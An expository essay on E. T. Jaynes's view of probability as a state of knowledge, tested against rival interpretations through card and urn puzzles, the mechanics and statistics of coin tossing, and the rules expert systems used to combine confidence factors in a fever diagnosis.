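# Probability as a State of Knowledge: Jaynes's View, Tested on Coins, Photons, Elections and New Businesses

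## The claim that probability is a state of knowledge, and its rivals

Probability theory assigns numbers from 0 to 1 to uncertain events and statements. Mathematicians agree almost entirely on how to calculate with these numbers, but they have never agreed on what the numbers describe. This disagreement matters outside philosophy because the answer determines whether it makes sense to speak of the probability of a single event, such as next year's election or a particular company's survival, or only of long runs of similar events.

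A dealer deals one card face down from a well-shuffled pack of 52. The player, who has not seen its face, puts the probability that it is the queen of hearts at 1/52. The dealer glimpsed that the card is red. Since 26 of the cards are red, the dealer's probability is 1/26. Neither of them has made a mistake, and the card's identity is already fixed. If the probability were a property of the card, as its weight is, at least one of them would have to be wrong.

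The physicist E. T. Jaynes built a theory of inference on cases like this. He held that a probability describes what someone knows about an event and is never a property of the event. Jaynes (1989) wrote in *Clearing Up Mysteries* that a reasoner *assigns* a probability to represent a state of knowledge, or calculates it from other probabilities, whereas a frequency is a property of the real world that people *measure* or estimate. The player's 1/52 is assigned, while the share of queens of hearts in ten thousand actual deals is a count, and anyone who counts carefully will get the same answer. The two numbers are often close, which is one reason people confuse them.

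So a failed prediction does not discredit the calculation behind it. For Jaynes, we learn from the failure that our information left out some controlling factor, and rejecting the method for that reason would be like disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell is annoying.

In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1995) says the state of knowledge belongs to an imaginary robot that reasons by fixed rules, or to anyone else who has the same information and follows the same rules. The probability is subjective in the sense that no physical experiment could measure it, but objective in the sense that the reasoner's hopes, fears and temperament don't affect it. The dealer and the player assign different probabilities only because they have different information.

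Jaynes called the opposite view the mind projection fallacy, after the film projector, which makes marks on film look like objects moving across a screen. *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) describes two forms of it. In form (A), people mistake "my own imagination" for a "real property of Nature". In form (B), they take "my own ignorance" to mean that "Nature is indeterminate". Statisticians commit (A) when they treat randomness as something that data possess, like mass or length, and design tests to detect it. Jaynes pointed out that one could write a hundred deterministic computer programs whose output would match the frequencies expected of random events. An experimenter who did not know the program would almost certainly never find the rule, and might then commit (B) by announcing that there was none. Jaynes thought quantum theory was full of this second error.

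The argument is sound but limited. Failing to find a cause proves neither that no cause exists nor that one always does. A physicist who proposes real chances in nature as a hypothesis, to be judged by its consequences, commits neither form of the fallacy. Jaynes accepted that anyone may state such a hypothesis precisely and test it against alternatives like any other.

### Four answers

The physicist Leslie Ballentine (2007), in *Objective and Subjective Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, shows how the main positions differ using a measurement with two possible results, one of which has a probability of 0.64 according to quantum theory. On one interpretation, this means that about 64 per cent of a long run of such measurements will give that result. On another, 0.64 describes the tendency of the next measurement to give that result, and on a third, it describes how strongly a person believes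 that it will.

Most twentieth-century statistics rests on the frequency view, whose founders include the English logician John Venn and, later, the mathematician Richard von Mises. *Honesty in Inference*, a review of Jaynes's book in American Scientist, gives the usual definition of an event's probability as the limit that its frequency approaches as the number of trials grows without end. The view is attractive because it seems to base probability on public facts. For the face-down card, a frequentist can say that 1/52 is the frequency of queens of hearts over all deals and 1/26 the frequency over deals where a glimpse showed red. But it is hard to say which of these series the card on the table belongs to. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this the reference class problem. Intuitively, all the relevant evidence picks out the right class, but Hájek (2023) observes in *Notes to Interpretations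 of Probability* that it is unclear what counts as relevant without already appealing to probabilities. Strict frequentists avoid the difficulty by not giving single events a probability at all.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wanted single events to have physical probabilities. He called such a probability a propensity, a tendency that belongs to the whole arrangement (the die together with the way of throwing it) rather than to the die alone. Jaynes reports that by 1959 Popper held this tendency to be physically real even in an individual throw. Jaynes replied that everyone since Galileo has known that results depend on the whole arrangement, and that unless Popper meant a physical influence, his propensity was supernatural. This reply leaves open whether a radioactive atom might have such a tendency. But the view has little to offer for the card, because no tendency remains once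 the card lies on the table, and a propensity theorist must say that player and dealer are talking about something other than propensity.

Subjective Bayesians hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets she would accept. The chapter *The subjective theory* recounts that Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy reached this view independently at about the same time. The view requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent, so that no bookmaker can offer her a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. De Finetti wrote that the reasons behind an evaluation need not come from any precise criterion, and that their value lies in the person's own psychological appreciation of them. A player may therefore, on a hunch, assign probability 1/10 to the card being the queen of hearts and spread the other 9/10 over the remaining cards.

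Objective Bayesians think that player has gone wrong. Their tradition runs from Pierre-Simon Laplace through the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, to whose memory Jaynes dedicated his book. In 1812 Laplace defined a probability as the ratio of favourable cases to all possible cases, when we have no reason to expect one case more than another. If a coin is loaded and nobody will say which way, his rule gives heads 1/2. The teaching notes *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* call this nonsense if probability is an objective property of the coin, since 1/2 is the one value a loaded coin cannot have. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes Laplace's side in *Probability is in the Mind*, from Read the Sequences. He argues that the coin under the hand has already landed, so 1/2 describes a person with no reason to favour either face. Both answers are right, because the notes are about the coin's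 behaviour over many tosses and Laplace's rule is about what to expect of this toss.

The weakness of Laplace's rule is that someone must first decide what the cases are. If we divide the throws of a die into "two" and "not two" and treat these as equally likely, the probability of a two is 1/2. The notes give the standard reply, that "not two" splits into five faces and we have no reason to think any face more likely than another. This is convincing for dice, but many real questions have no obvious set of cases to count, and Jaynes spent much of his career looking for rules to replace the counting.

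Jaynes and de Finetti both rejected physical chance but disagreed about almost everything else. De Finetti opened his 1974 treatise with the line "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints with a commentary. He compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. Unlike de Finetti, Jaynes thought that two people with the same information must assign the same probability. They also disagreed over infinite sets. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, says he believed for some time that he and de Finetti were close, and then found "little more than a loose philosophical agreement". He blamed de Finetti's treatment of infinity for needless paradoxes. For example, Jaynes said that the probability that a whole number is even could be anything between 0 and 1 until someone specifies the sequence of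 finite sets that approaches the infinite one.

Some philosophers accept several concepts of probability. The entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability, interpretations of* (1998) lists five and states that none of them captures every legitimate use of the word. Ballentine once proposed that Jaynes's logic was the concept from which the others followed, then partly withdrew the proposal. He now separates a statement about whether something is true, given certain information, from a statement about how strongly somebody believes it, and he complains that Jaynes moves between them "effortlessly, and perhaps even unconsciously". The complaint has some merit, because "state of knowledge" can mean either a body of information or a person's frame of mind. Jaynes's robot resolves this ambiguity only for readers who agree that there is one right way to reason from the information.

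### The three rules

All four camps calculate in the same way. Write P(A | C) for the probability of A given information C. The sum rule is that a statement and its denial share a total of 1:

P(A | C) + P(not-A | C) = 1.

The product rule gives the probability that two things are both true:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

For frequentists, these rules are facts about proportions. It is less obvious why degrees of belief should obey them too. Jaynes relied on a theorem by the physicist R. T. Cox, who argued that any other rules lead to contradictions.

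Yudkowsky has a card puzzle that uses both the product rule and the sum rule. Someone holds two cards drawn at random from four: the ace of spades, the ace of hearts, the two of spades and the two of hearts. The probability that the first card is an ace is 1/2. If it is, one ace remains among three cards, so by the product rule the probability of a pair of aces is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A pair of twos has the same probability, so by the sum rule the probability that the holder has at least one ace is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6.

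Now ask her, "Do you have at least one ace?" and suppose that she truthfully answers yes. Bayes's theorem, the third rule, gives the new probability of a pair. It comes from writing the product rule in both orders and dividing:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here H is the hypothesis that she has two aces and E is her answer. P(H), the *prior*, is 1/6. P(E | H), the *likelihood*, is 1, because she must say yes if she has two aces. P(E) is 5/6. The *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, is therefore (1 × 1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5.

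If the questioner instead asks, "Do you have the ace of spades?", the prior probability of a yes is only 1/2, so a yes gives a posterior of (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. The two answers lead to different probabilities because the two questions rule out different hands. This can seem absurd, since anyone with at least one ace has either the ace of spades or the ace of hearts, and a yes about either suit would give 1/3. Yudkowsky attributes the apparent paradox to thinking of the probability as a property of the cards. The probability also depends on how she came to give the answer. If she had volunteered the name of an ace she held, choosing by a coin toss when she had both, then hearing "the ace of spades" would put the probability back at 1/5.

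### Evidence from the second ball

In the card puzzle, the information arrived after the deal, and nobody thinks the answer changed the hand. People find the same point harder to accept when the information is itself a later event, as in Jaynes's favourite example, which used an urn.

An urn holds two red balls and two white ones. Someone blindfolded draws them out one at a time, without replacement. An onlooker misses the first draw but sees a red ball come out on the second. Given what she saw, what is the probability that the first ball was red?

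Before she saw any balls, her probability that the first was red was 1/2. The four balls can come out in six equally probable orders: RRWW, RWRW, RWWR, WRRW, WRWR and WWRR. Three of these have red in second place, and only RRWW also has red in first place, so seeing a red second ball lowers her probability to 1/3. The product rule gives the same result. Two reds in a row have probability 1/6, red on the second draw has probability 1/2, and 1/6 divided by 1/2 is 1/3.

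The second draw cannot affect the first, but she learns from it that one red ball was still in the urn after the first draw, which leaves fewer red balls that could have come out first. If the urn starts with one red ball and one white, for example, and the second ball is red, the first was certainly white.

Jaynes then supposes that she learns only that red turned up *at least once* on the second and third draws. The probability that the first ball was red is now 2/5, because five of the six orders fit this information (all but RWWR) and two of those five begin with red. The probability falls less than before, though many people expect it to fall further.

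Physical causes act forward in time, but we can infer in either direction. Jaynes concluded that a conditional probability P(A | B) does not measure how much B caused A. The sound of rain on a window makes it nearly certain that there are clouds, and bones in Wyoming are evidence that dinosaurs lived there. In both cases we infer a cause from its effect.

Jaynes aimed this argument at Popper, and it is a problem for any propensity theory that reads every probability of A given B as a tendency of B to produce A. Nobody would say that the second ball had a tendency of 1/3 to make the first one red. Philosophers call this difficulty Humphreys' paradox, but according to Hájek, Donald Gillies argues that it does not force propensity theorists to give up the standard rules. The urn is not a problem for frequentists, because if the draw is repeated thousands of times, about a third of the runs in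 which the second ball was red will have begun with red. Jaynes therefore overstated his case for the urn when he wrote that conventional probability theory cannot account for such simple inferences. He overstated it less for the dinosaurs, where there is no series of repeated trials to count.

Another example from the same paper is closer to laboratory work. Suppose a detector clicks at a steady average of 60 an hour, so the best forecast for the first ten minutes is 10 clicks. We then learn from the log that there were 90 clicks in the hour, but not when they occurred. The best estimate for the first ten minutes is now 15. The average rate no longer enters the calculation, even though on the usual account it is the only thing driving the clicks. Jaynes calculates that using the hourly total reduces the mean squared error of the estimate to five sixths of what it was. A frequentist can confirm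 this improvement by simulation without accepting Jaynes's view of probability.

### Spiegelhalter and Costa

The statistician David Spiegelhalter took up the old argument in a December 2024 essay in *Nature*, later reprinted in Scientific American as *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He describes flipping a coin in front of an audience, who readily give the probability of heads as "50–50". Then he peeks at the coin, covers it and asks again. They hesitate and repeat the number, although nothing random is left. Sometimes the coin has two heads, so even their first answer depended on trusting him. He notes that we can check a forecast of tomorrow's temperature with a thermometer, but no instrument can show that a 70 per cent chance of rain is the true one. He finds the frequentist's infinite repetitions unrealistic, and he thinks a person's real tendency to have a heart attack in the next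 ten years is practically impossible to verify.

Spiegelhalter leaves the quantum world aside and makes an exception for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, where long-run behaviour is so stable that one might reasonably speak of "the" probability. Everywhere else, he regards probabilities as personal or collective judgements. That puts him nearer to de Finetti than to Jaynes, and he ends by relying on one of de Finetti's theorems. A series of events is *exchangeable* for someone if their order makes no difference to her probabilities. De Finetti proved that such a person should reason as if the events were independent and all had the same fixed but unknown chance, with her uncertainty spread over the possible values of that chance, so her beliefs alone are enough to justify talking about chances. The theorem in this form needs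 a series that could go on for ever. Draws from the four-ball urn are exchangeable too, but no fixed chance can reproduce them, because each red drawn makes another red less probable. Spiegelhalter concludes that probability "probably does not exist", though it is often useful to act as if it did.

In *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"* (2026), Tommaso Costa, a researcher at the University of Turin, agrees that probabilities are not an objective feature of the world. But he objects to the "as if", which he thinks turns probability into a convenient fiction. Costa writes that de Finetti denied only that probability exists in nature. It still exists as coherent degrees of belief, and for both de Finetti and Jaynes its rules bind anyone who wants to avoid incoherence.

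This is a correct reading of de Finetti but a less secure criticism of Spiegelhalter. He offers the closing line as his own aphorism, not de Finetti's, and he finds it useful to pretend that there are objective chances, which de Finetti's theorem permits. He also does not treat the rules of probability as optional, since he cites Ramsey's derivation of them from preferences among gambles. Quoted alone, however, the aphorism does suggest that the rules are a convenience one could drop, which neither de Finetti nor Jaynes would have accepted.

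## A tossed coin

People who believe in physical chance often start with the example of a coin. They say that a fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, a loaded one has some other probability, and anyone can discover the number by tossing the coin often enough. The statistician Harald Cramér made the same claim about dice in 1946, writing that we should regard the probabilities of the faces as "physical constants of the particular die", comparable to its size and weight.

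Jaynes thought this showed contempt for the laws of mechanics. In *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), a draft chapter of his book, he turned it into a claim that can be checked with physics. Suppose one face of a coin is heavier than the other, so that the centre of gravity lies a distance x from the middle. If the share of heads is a property of the coin, each value of x must have one fixed share of heads, no matter who tosses the coin or how.

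### Controlling a caught coin

In the toss before a football match, the coin rises at least nine feet, spends about a second and a half in the air, and lands in the tosser's hand. Nothing but air touches the coin in flight, so it keeps its angular momentum, which we can picture as an arrow. For a wheel, the arrow points along the axle. For a coin that flips end over end, it lies in the plane of the coin, and for a coin that spins flat, like a pizza base, it points straight out of one face. Most tosses mix flipping and spinning, so the arrow is at a slant to the coin and the coin wobbles around it.

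The arrow keeps its direction throughout the flight, and the coin keeps the same angle to the arrow. Someone looking at the coin from the direction in which the arrow points would therefore see the same face all the way, even if the coin seems to tumble wildly from anywhere else. A tosser can cheat by launching the coin with a twist that puts the arrow on the heads side and catching it on a palm held at right angles to the arrow. Jaynes concluded that a person could, after some practice, call every toss correctly, and that loading the coin would make no difference. Loading moves the point of the coin that follows a smooth arc through the air, but it doesn't change the tumbling. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery also thought that uneven density would not matter for a caught coin, though Li (2023), in *Dynamics and Probability in the Toss of a Coin*, points out that they gave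 only an informal argument.

Jaynes deduced that perfect accuracy was possible, but ordinary people do much less well. *Coin tosses can be easily rigged* (2009) describes an experiment in which 13 junior doctors in Vancouver each flipped a coin 300 times, trying for heads. All of them got more heads than tails, seven of them significantly more, and the best got 68 per cent heads. Engineers at Harvard built Diaconis a mechanical flipper, and according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a coin it launches in exactly the same way each time always lands the same way.

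### The jar lid

Someone who believes a coin has its own probability might object that catching the coin spoils the experiment, and that letting it bounce on a table would reveal the true probability. Jaynes tested this in his kitchen, using the lid of a small pickle jar as a loaded coin. The lid was 2⅝ inches across and ⅜ inch high. Its centre of gravity lay 0.12 inches from the middle, towards the flat top, as he confirmed by hanging the lid from its edge. He called it "heads" when the lid came to rest with its inside facing up, because the heavy side was then at the bottom, where most people would expect it to end. He practised each of three throwing methods ten times, then tossed the lid about six feet up and let it fall on smooth linoleum.

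In the flat spin, he held the lid with the face he wanted on top and launched it so that the angular momentum was vertical. The lid may wobble on such a toss, but the same face stays uppermost until it hits the floor, and usually afterwards. He did this once for heads and once for tails. In the edge spin, the lid spins on its rim about a vertical axis before it falls to one side. The loading matters a great deal here, but in the opposite direction to the one most people expect, because the spin brings the lid to rest with its centre of gravity high. In the end-over-end toss, the lid turns about a horizontal axis and bounces until it can no longer turn over.

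| How Jaynes tossed the lid | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Flat spin, aiming for heads | 100 | 99 |
| Flat spin, aiming for tails | 50 | 0 |
| Edge spin | 100 | 0 |
| End over end | 100 | 54 |

In about thirty of the edge spins, the lid looked for a while as if it would settle on heads, but each time it righted itself and turned over.

Jaynes did the tossing himself and knew what he hoped to see, but unconscious bias couldn't plausibly account for the difference between 99 heads and none. The 54 heads are weaker evidence. A long-run share of anywhere from about 45 to 63 per cent could easily produce that result, so it doesn't show that loading has no effect on the end-over-end toss, and Jaynes himself expected a small effect. Even so, x alone doesn't determine the share of heads, because the same lid, with the same x, gave anything from no heads to 99 in 100, depending on how Jaynes tossed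 it. A run of heads may therefore come from a loaded coin or from a way of tossing that favours heads, and equal numbers of heads and tails may come from an unloaded coin or from a way of tossing that cancels the effect of the loading.

Jaynes could see no way to define a *fair* toss except as one that gives a certain frequency of heads. This makes it circular to argue that all of these methods are cheating and that a fair toss would reveal the true probability. He asked how high a fair toss must be if six inches is not enough, and in what proportions we should mix the methods if a fair toss is some random mixture of them.

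The jar lid is a good objection to Cramér, who assigned the probability to the die alone. It is less effective against someone who describes a method of tossing without mentioning the result ("flick it with the thumb, catch it in the hand") and then counts. The count gives a valid frequency, but it describes the coin, the method and the people who tossed it together. Popper assigned his propensities to the whole arrangement, so the jar lid doesn't refute him either.

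### The regress

Jaynes had another argument that does apply to Popper. Once we understand how a toss works, we know that the launch determines the result, so the probability of heads is the probability of the launches that lead to heads. A believer in physical chance can reply that the launches themselves have physical chances. But a launch results from an earlier process in the tosser's nerves and muscles, and once physiologists understand that process, the question moves back to the state of her muscles a moment before, and so on without end. At each stage, defenders of physical chance can appeal to it only until somebody works out the mechanism. Jaynes compared them to the theologians who gave up one claim about nature after another as astronomy and biology advanced. He thought that something that always recedes when we look closely can exist only in our imagination.

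Jaynes imagined people living under permanent cloud to show how a statistical law might hide a mechanism. They never saw the planets and so were slow to discover mechanics. They would notice that coins show both sides about equally often, treat this as a fundamental law, and confirm it with ever more tosses. They would scorn anyone who suggested that the launch determines the result, because no hand could control a coin well enough to prove it. The law would fail once somebody built a precise enough machine. Jaynes meant this as a parable about quantum theory, but Diaconis's coin flipper is such a machine.

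The regress shows that a deterministic process can't create chance, so any chance in the result must have been in the starting conditions. It doesn't rule out real chance somewhere in the series of earlier processes. If atoms decay by real chance, and if such events influence a tosser's muscles enough, the regress stops there. Whether nature contains real chance events is a question for quantum physics.

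The regress also does not change the facts about how often people launch coins in one way or another. Jaynes accepted this, and wrote that a long series of tosses reveals, crudely and incompletely, how the starting conditions vary from one toss to the next.

### How people actually toss coins

In 2007, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery predicted that a coin tossed naturally, with no attempt to cheat, would land slightly more often on the side that faced up at the start. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who later helped run the largest test of this prediction, wrote in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* that the explanation seemed counterintuitive to him, since a coin has no memory of where it started.

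The calculation is short. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) sets it out step by step. Let ψ be the angle between the angular momentum and a line sticking straight out of the starting face. Let θ be the coin's position in its wobble, which runs from 0° to 360° and then repeats. The amount by which the starting face points upward, from 1 (fully up) to −1 (fully down), is

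cos²ψ + sin²ψ × cos θ.

The second term goes up and down equally. The first is never negative, and it shifts the whole cycle towards the starting side. With ψ = 60°, for example, the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 × cos θ, which is negative only when cos θ is below −1/3. That is 39.2 per cent of the cycle, so the starting side is up for the other 60.8 per cent. If the tosser has no control over where in the cycle she catches the coin, this share of the cycle is also the probability that it lands as it started. The general formula, for angles between 45° and 135°, is

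p = 1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(cot²ψ).

A perfect end-over-end flip has ψ = 90° and gives a probability of exactly one half. At 80° the probability is 0.510. Below 45° the coin never turns over, though it may look as if it does, which makes this kind of toss useful to a cheat. Diaconis and his colleagues filmed 27 natural flips with a high-speed camera and estimated a probability of about 51 per cent from the angles they measured.

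An effect this small is hard to detect by counting how coins land. Two Berkeley students, Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku, tossed a coin 20,000 times each. Larwood always started with heads up and got 10,231 heads, and Ku always started with tails up and got 10,014 tails. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) settled the question with 350,757 flips. Forty-eight people, nearly all of them co-authors, flipped 44 kinds of coin, caught them in the hand and recorded which side was up before and after each flip. They filmed themselves, and some flipped for up to twelve hours in a day.

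The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, with an uncertainty of less than 0.2 percentage points either way. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.0 per cent, so there was no sign that coins favour heads. The 44 kinds of coin hardly differed, but the tossers' same-side rates ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent. Bartoš and colleagues estimated that a typical person's same-side rate started at about 51.5 per cent and fell with more flips, and they suggest that some 10,000 flips may be enough to remove the bias almost completely. The rate may fall because practice makes the flips less wobbly, though they could not rule out tiredness or fading attention. Without the four most biased tossers, the overall rate is 50.6 per cent, still clearly above one half.

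The study is a very good measurement of a coin's frequencies, but it gives little support to the idea that the probability is a property of the coin. The exact one half for heads came from the coin's symmetry and from a procedure that mixed the starting sides, while the 50.8 per cent came from the way people toss coins.

### Four observers of one toss

Suppose a coin is tossed once, starting with heads up, by the person whose flips landed on the side they started on 60.1 per cent of the time in 2,800 flips. Four people want to know the probability of heads.

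Ana was looking the other way, so she doesn't know which side faced up at the start. Even if she has read about wobbling, she doesn't know which side it favours this time. If p is the probability that the coin lands with the same side up as at the start, her probability of heads is ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p), which is 1/2 whatever p is.

Ben saw that heads was up, and he knows the result of the big study. His probability is 0.508.

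Carla saw which side was up at the start and also knows the tosser's record, so she says about 0.60. She might go a little lower, because the most extreme record among 48 people is probably partly luck. If the tosser had been the person who scored 48.7 per cent in 1,600 flips, she would have had good reason to say about 0.50 rather than 0.487, because that score is within the range of luck for an unbiased tosser and a wobble can only favour the starting side.

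Dan has filmed the launch with a high-speed camera and calculated the coin's flight up to the catch. He finds that it will land tails, so his probability of heads is close to 0.

| Observer | What the observer knows | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nothing about the start | 0.50 |
| Ben | Heads was up | 0.508 |
| Carla | Heads was up, and who tossed | about 0.60 |
| Dan | The measured launch | close to 0 |

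On Jaynes's view, all four are right, just as the dealer and the player were both right about the face-down card. A frequentist can account for most of these numbers too. Ana's is the frequency of heads among all tosses, Ben's the frequency among tosses that start with heads up, and Carla's roughly the frequency among this tosser's flips. But if someone asks which of them is *the* probability of this toss, the frequentist has no answer, and the propensity theorist's answer is awkward. If the tendency belongs to the complete arrangement, which includes the launch, then it is Dan's 0. Ben and Carla would then be wrong about the tendency, though each has made good use of what they know.

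Knowing a coin's starting side is worth about $19 over a thousand one-dollar bets, according to *Flipped coins found not to be as fair as thought* (2023). That roughly fits the study's estimate that coins land on their starting side 51.0 per cent of the time, which gives equal weight to each person who flipped coins. The estimate for all flips together, 50.8 per cent, would give about $15.

Ana's probability of 1/2 for one toss also doesn't imply that about half of a long run of tosses will be heads. Jaynes separated the claim that heads and tails are equally probable on one toss from the stronger claim that every *sequence* of heads and tails is equally probable. Suppose Ana learns that the coin and the tosser together favour one face by 60 to 40 on every toss, but not which face. She still gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2. For two tosses, however, two heads have probability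 ½ × 0.6² + ½ × 0.4² = 0.26, as do two tails, while heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads have 0.24 each. Someone who knows that both the coin and the tossing are symmetrical would give all four sequences 0.25, and could predict that about half of the next million tosses will be heads. Ana would expect either about 60 per cent or about 40 per cent. Many people object that Laplace gets a long-run frequency out of mere ignorance, but they have confused Ana's state of knowledge with the better-informed one.

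### Why one half is so stable

The mechanics of coin tossing provide a strong reply to all this. If probabilities only describe what people know, why do coins tossed by strangers in different countries and centuries keep landing heads about half the time? And why do people with very different opinions about how tossers behave all arrive at a probability of one half?

Henri Poincaré gave the answer for roulette, called the method of arbitrary functions, and the mathematician Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s. Math Tourist's *Coin Toss Randomness* (2021) describes the mathematician Joseph Keller's version for coins, in which the launches that lead to heads and those that lead to tails form sets of equal size at high launch speeds.

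In a simple model, a coin starts heads up, flips end over end without wobbling, and lands in the hand after exactly half a second. At 20 turns a second it makes 10 turns and shows heads, while at 21 it makes 10.5 and shows tails. It shows heads whenever the number of turns is within a quarter of a whole number. Spin rates from 19.5 to 20.5 turns a second therefore give heads, rates from 20.5 to 21.5 give tails, and the outcome keeps alternating in bands one turn per second wide.

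Now let the tosser's spin rates vary around an average of 20 turns a second, following a bell curve. The probability of heads depends on how widely they are spread:

| Typical deviation from 20 turns a second (standard deviation) | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 0.685 |
| 1 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.500 |

With a standard deviation of 2 turns a second, the difference from one half is about two parts in a billion. The shape of the curve hardly matters either. If the curve falls in a straight line from its peak at 10 turns a second to zero at 30, the chance of heads is again one half. More turns make the bands narrower. In Jaynes's example, the coin turns fifty times, and a 1 per cent change in the rate of spin is enough to swap heads for tails.

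In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Strevens uses *strike ratio* to mean the share of launches within any small range that give a certain result. In the model, the strike ratio for heads is one half. On a wheel of fortune with a third of its sections red, the strike ratio for red is one third. For a wobbling coin, the corresponding ratio is the same-side probability of Diaconis and his colleagues, which is why their formula depends on the angle of the wobble and very little on the tosser's timing habits.

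Strevens thinks that the strike ratio supports predictions that a bare frequency does not. He imagines a nation that has had 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. Nobody would expect about 10 per cent of its future presidents to be called James. But if we tossed a coin another 500 times, we would expect about half the tosses to come up heads, even if the coin had a different portrait on it. The mechanics of the toss explain the frequency of heads, and nothing comparable explains the frequency of Jameses. This is a real difference in the world, and anyone who says that probability is only a state of knowledge needs to account for it.

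### Does this restore physical chance?

Jaynes also describes the launches that give heads and those that give tails as forming alternating stripes, and he credits Poincaré with the general point. He takes the spread of launches to describe what we know about the tosser's skill. The dispute is therefore about whether the stripes make the resulting probability physical.

In the top row of the table, a tosser who always spins the coin at between 19.5 and 20.5 turns a second always gets heads, even though the bands are the same for her as for everyone else. The method works for almost any spread of launches, provided the spread is smooth enough that neighbouring bands get about equal weight. Strevens concedes that the dynamics alone can't guarantee this smoothness. He rejects the argument that the condition weakens and finally disappears as spins get faster, because human hands can't spin things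 beyond a certain speed, and how a wheel or a coin behaves at impossible speeds has no bearing on how it behaves at possible ones.

He stops Jaynes's regress by using counts of launches. On his definition, heads has a physical probability equal to its strike ratio if the bands have the right structure and the actual launches are smoothly spread in nearly all long series of tosses. These counts are plain facts, so the definition doesn't assume any earlier chances.

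The repair makes the probability of one person's toss depend on how other people toss. If enough people learned to cheat, it would no longer be true that nearly all long series are smooth, and honest tosses would lose their probability along with crooked ones. Strevens could avoid this by counting only tosses of the same type, but then he would have to say what makes tosses the same type, a question close to Jaynes's about what makes a toss fair.

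De Canson's *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2022) makes a more basic objection. The method is a mathematical theorem, and its only probabilities are those somebody assigns to the launches. If those are frequencies, the theorem gives the frequency of launches that lead to heads, and if they are degrees of belief, it gives a degree of belief. The dynamics can't turn one into the other. She is arguing against several philosophers, including Charlotte Werndl, who wrote that the method shows how probabilities can be real features of the world even when the laws are deterministic. De Canson's objection is right about the theorem, but it doesn't refute Strevens's definition, because he openly adds the frequencies himself.

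Others base the missing spread of launches on belief. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, takes it from the degrees of belief that a reasonable person could start with. Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, develops a suggestion by the subjective Bayesian L. J. Savage into a notion of chance that is compatible with deterministic laws. On accounts like these, reasonable people who disagree about the launches still agree about heads, because their differences average out over the bands. This explains the agreement without the kind of physical chance Cramér had in mind, and Jaynes could have accepted nearly all of it.

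The bands and the record of how people have launched their coins are both physical, and together they explain why half of all tosses come up heads. Someone who believes in physical chance may call that one half the chance of heads on a particular toss, but she must then accept that Dan, who has measured the launch, would be foolish to base his bet on it.

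## Combining two uncertain facts in a fever diagnosis

Jaynes and the frequentists can do different arithmetic when combining several uncertain facts about one person. With a coin, both arrive at about one half, so their disagreement can look like a matter of wording. In the 1980s, programmers built *expert systems*, which applied specialists' rules of thumb to individual cases. Many attached a "confidence factor" from 0 to 100 to each fact. Dan Shafer, who explained the method in 1989, warned that such a factor is very different from a probability. He took a probability to describe how likely any one item in a group is to have some attribute, so for a single patient it "does not enter into the issue".

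Jaynes replied with Shafer's own example. Let A be "the patient's temperature is above 101°F" and B be "the patient has been resting for an hour". If both are true, the patient has a fever. Shafer listed three popular ways to get the confidence factor for a fever from the factors for A and B: take the smaller, multiply them, or average them. He thought the GURU program was much better because its users could choose among seven rules. Jaynes remarked sarcastically that this showed "the poverty of Bayesian analysis", which has only one rule.

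### Minimum, product and average

Suppose the doctor is 80 per cent confident that the temperature is above 101 and 60 per cent confident that the patient has been resting. The minimum rule makes her 60 per cent confident of a fever, the product rule 48 per cent and the average rule 70 per cent.

The average can't be right. A patient has a fever in Shafer's sense only after resting, so the doctor can't reasonably be more confident that the patient has a fever than that the patient has rested. If she used the average, she would still be 40 per cent confident of a fever even when she knew for certain that the patient had just run up the stairs.

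To choose between the other two, we need to know how A and B are related. Jaynes pointed out that exercise raises the temperature, so learning that the patient has been resting should make a high reading less probable. Imagine 100 patients about whom the doctor has the same information. Sixty have been resting, and 42 of those have a temperature above 101. So do 38 of the 40 who have not been resting. As before, 80 have a high temperature and 60 have been resting, but only 42 have a fever. Multiplying 80 per cent by 60 per cent gives 48 per cent, which is too high. The correct calculation is 60 per cent times 70 per cent, the share of *resting* patients who have a high temperature. The minimum would be right only if every resting patient had a high temperature.

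No rule that uses only the two confidence factors can always be right. Suppose the doctor is 50 per cent confident of A, and therefore 50 per cent confident of not-A. Her confidence in "A and A" should be 50 per cent, and her confidence in "A and not-A" should be zero. But any such rule must give the same answer for both, because the inputs are 50 and 50 each time. The expert systems lacked a *conditional* confidence factor, the confidence in A given B.

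With three facts, the average also depends on the order in which the doctor combines them. Let C be "the patient has not just had a hot bath", with a confidence of 20 per cent. If she averages A with B and then averages the result with C, she gets 45 per cent. If she starts with B and C and then brings in A, she gets 60 per cent. Jaynes said that any rule not mathematically equivalent to the product rule would have this inconsistency for more than two statements. He was wrong about the minimum, which gives 20 per cent in any order.

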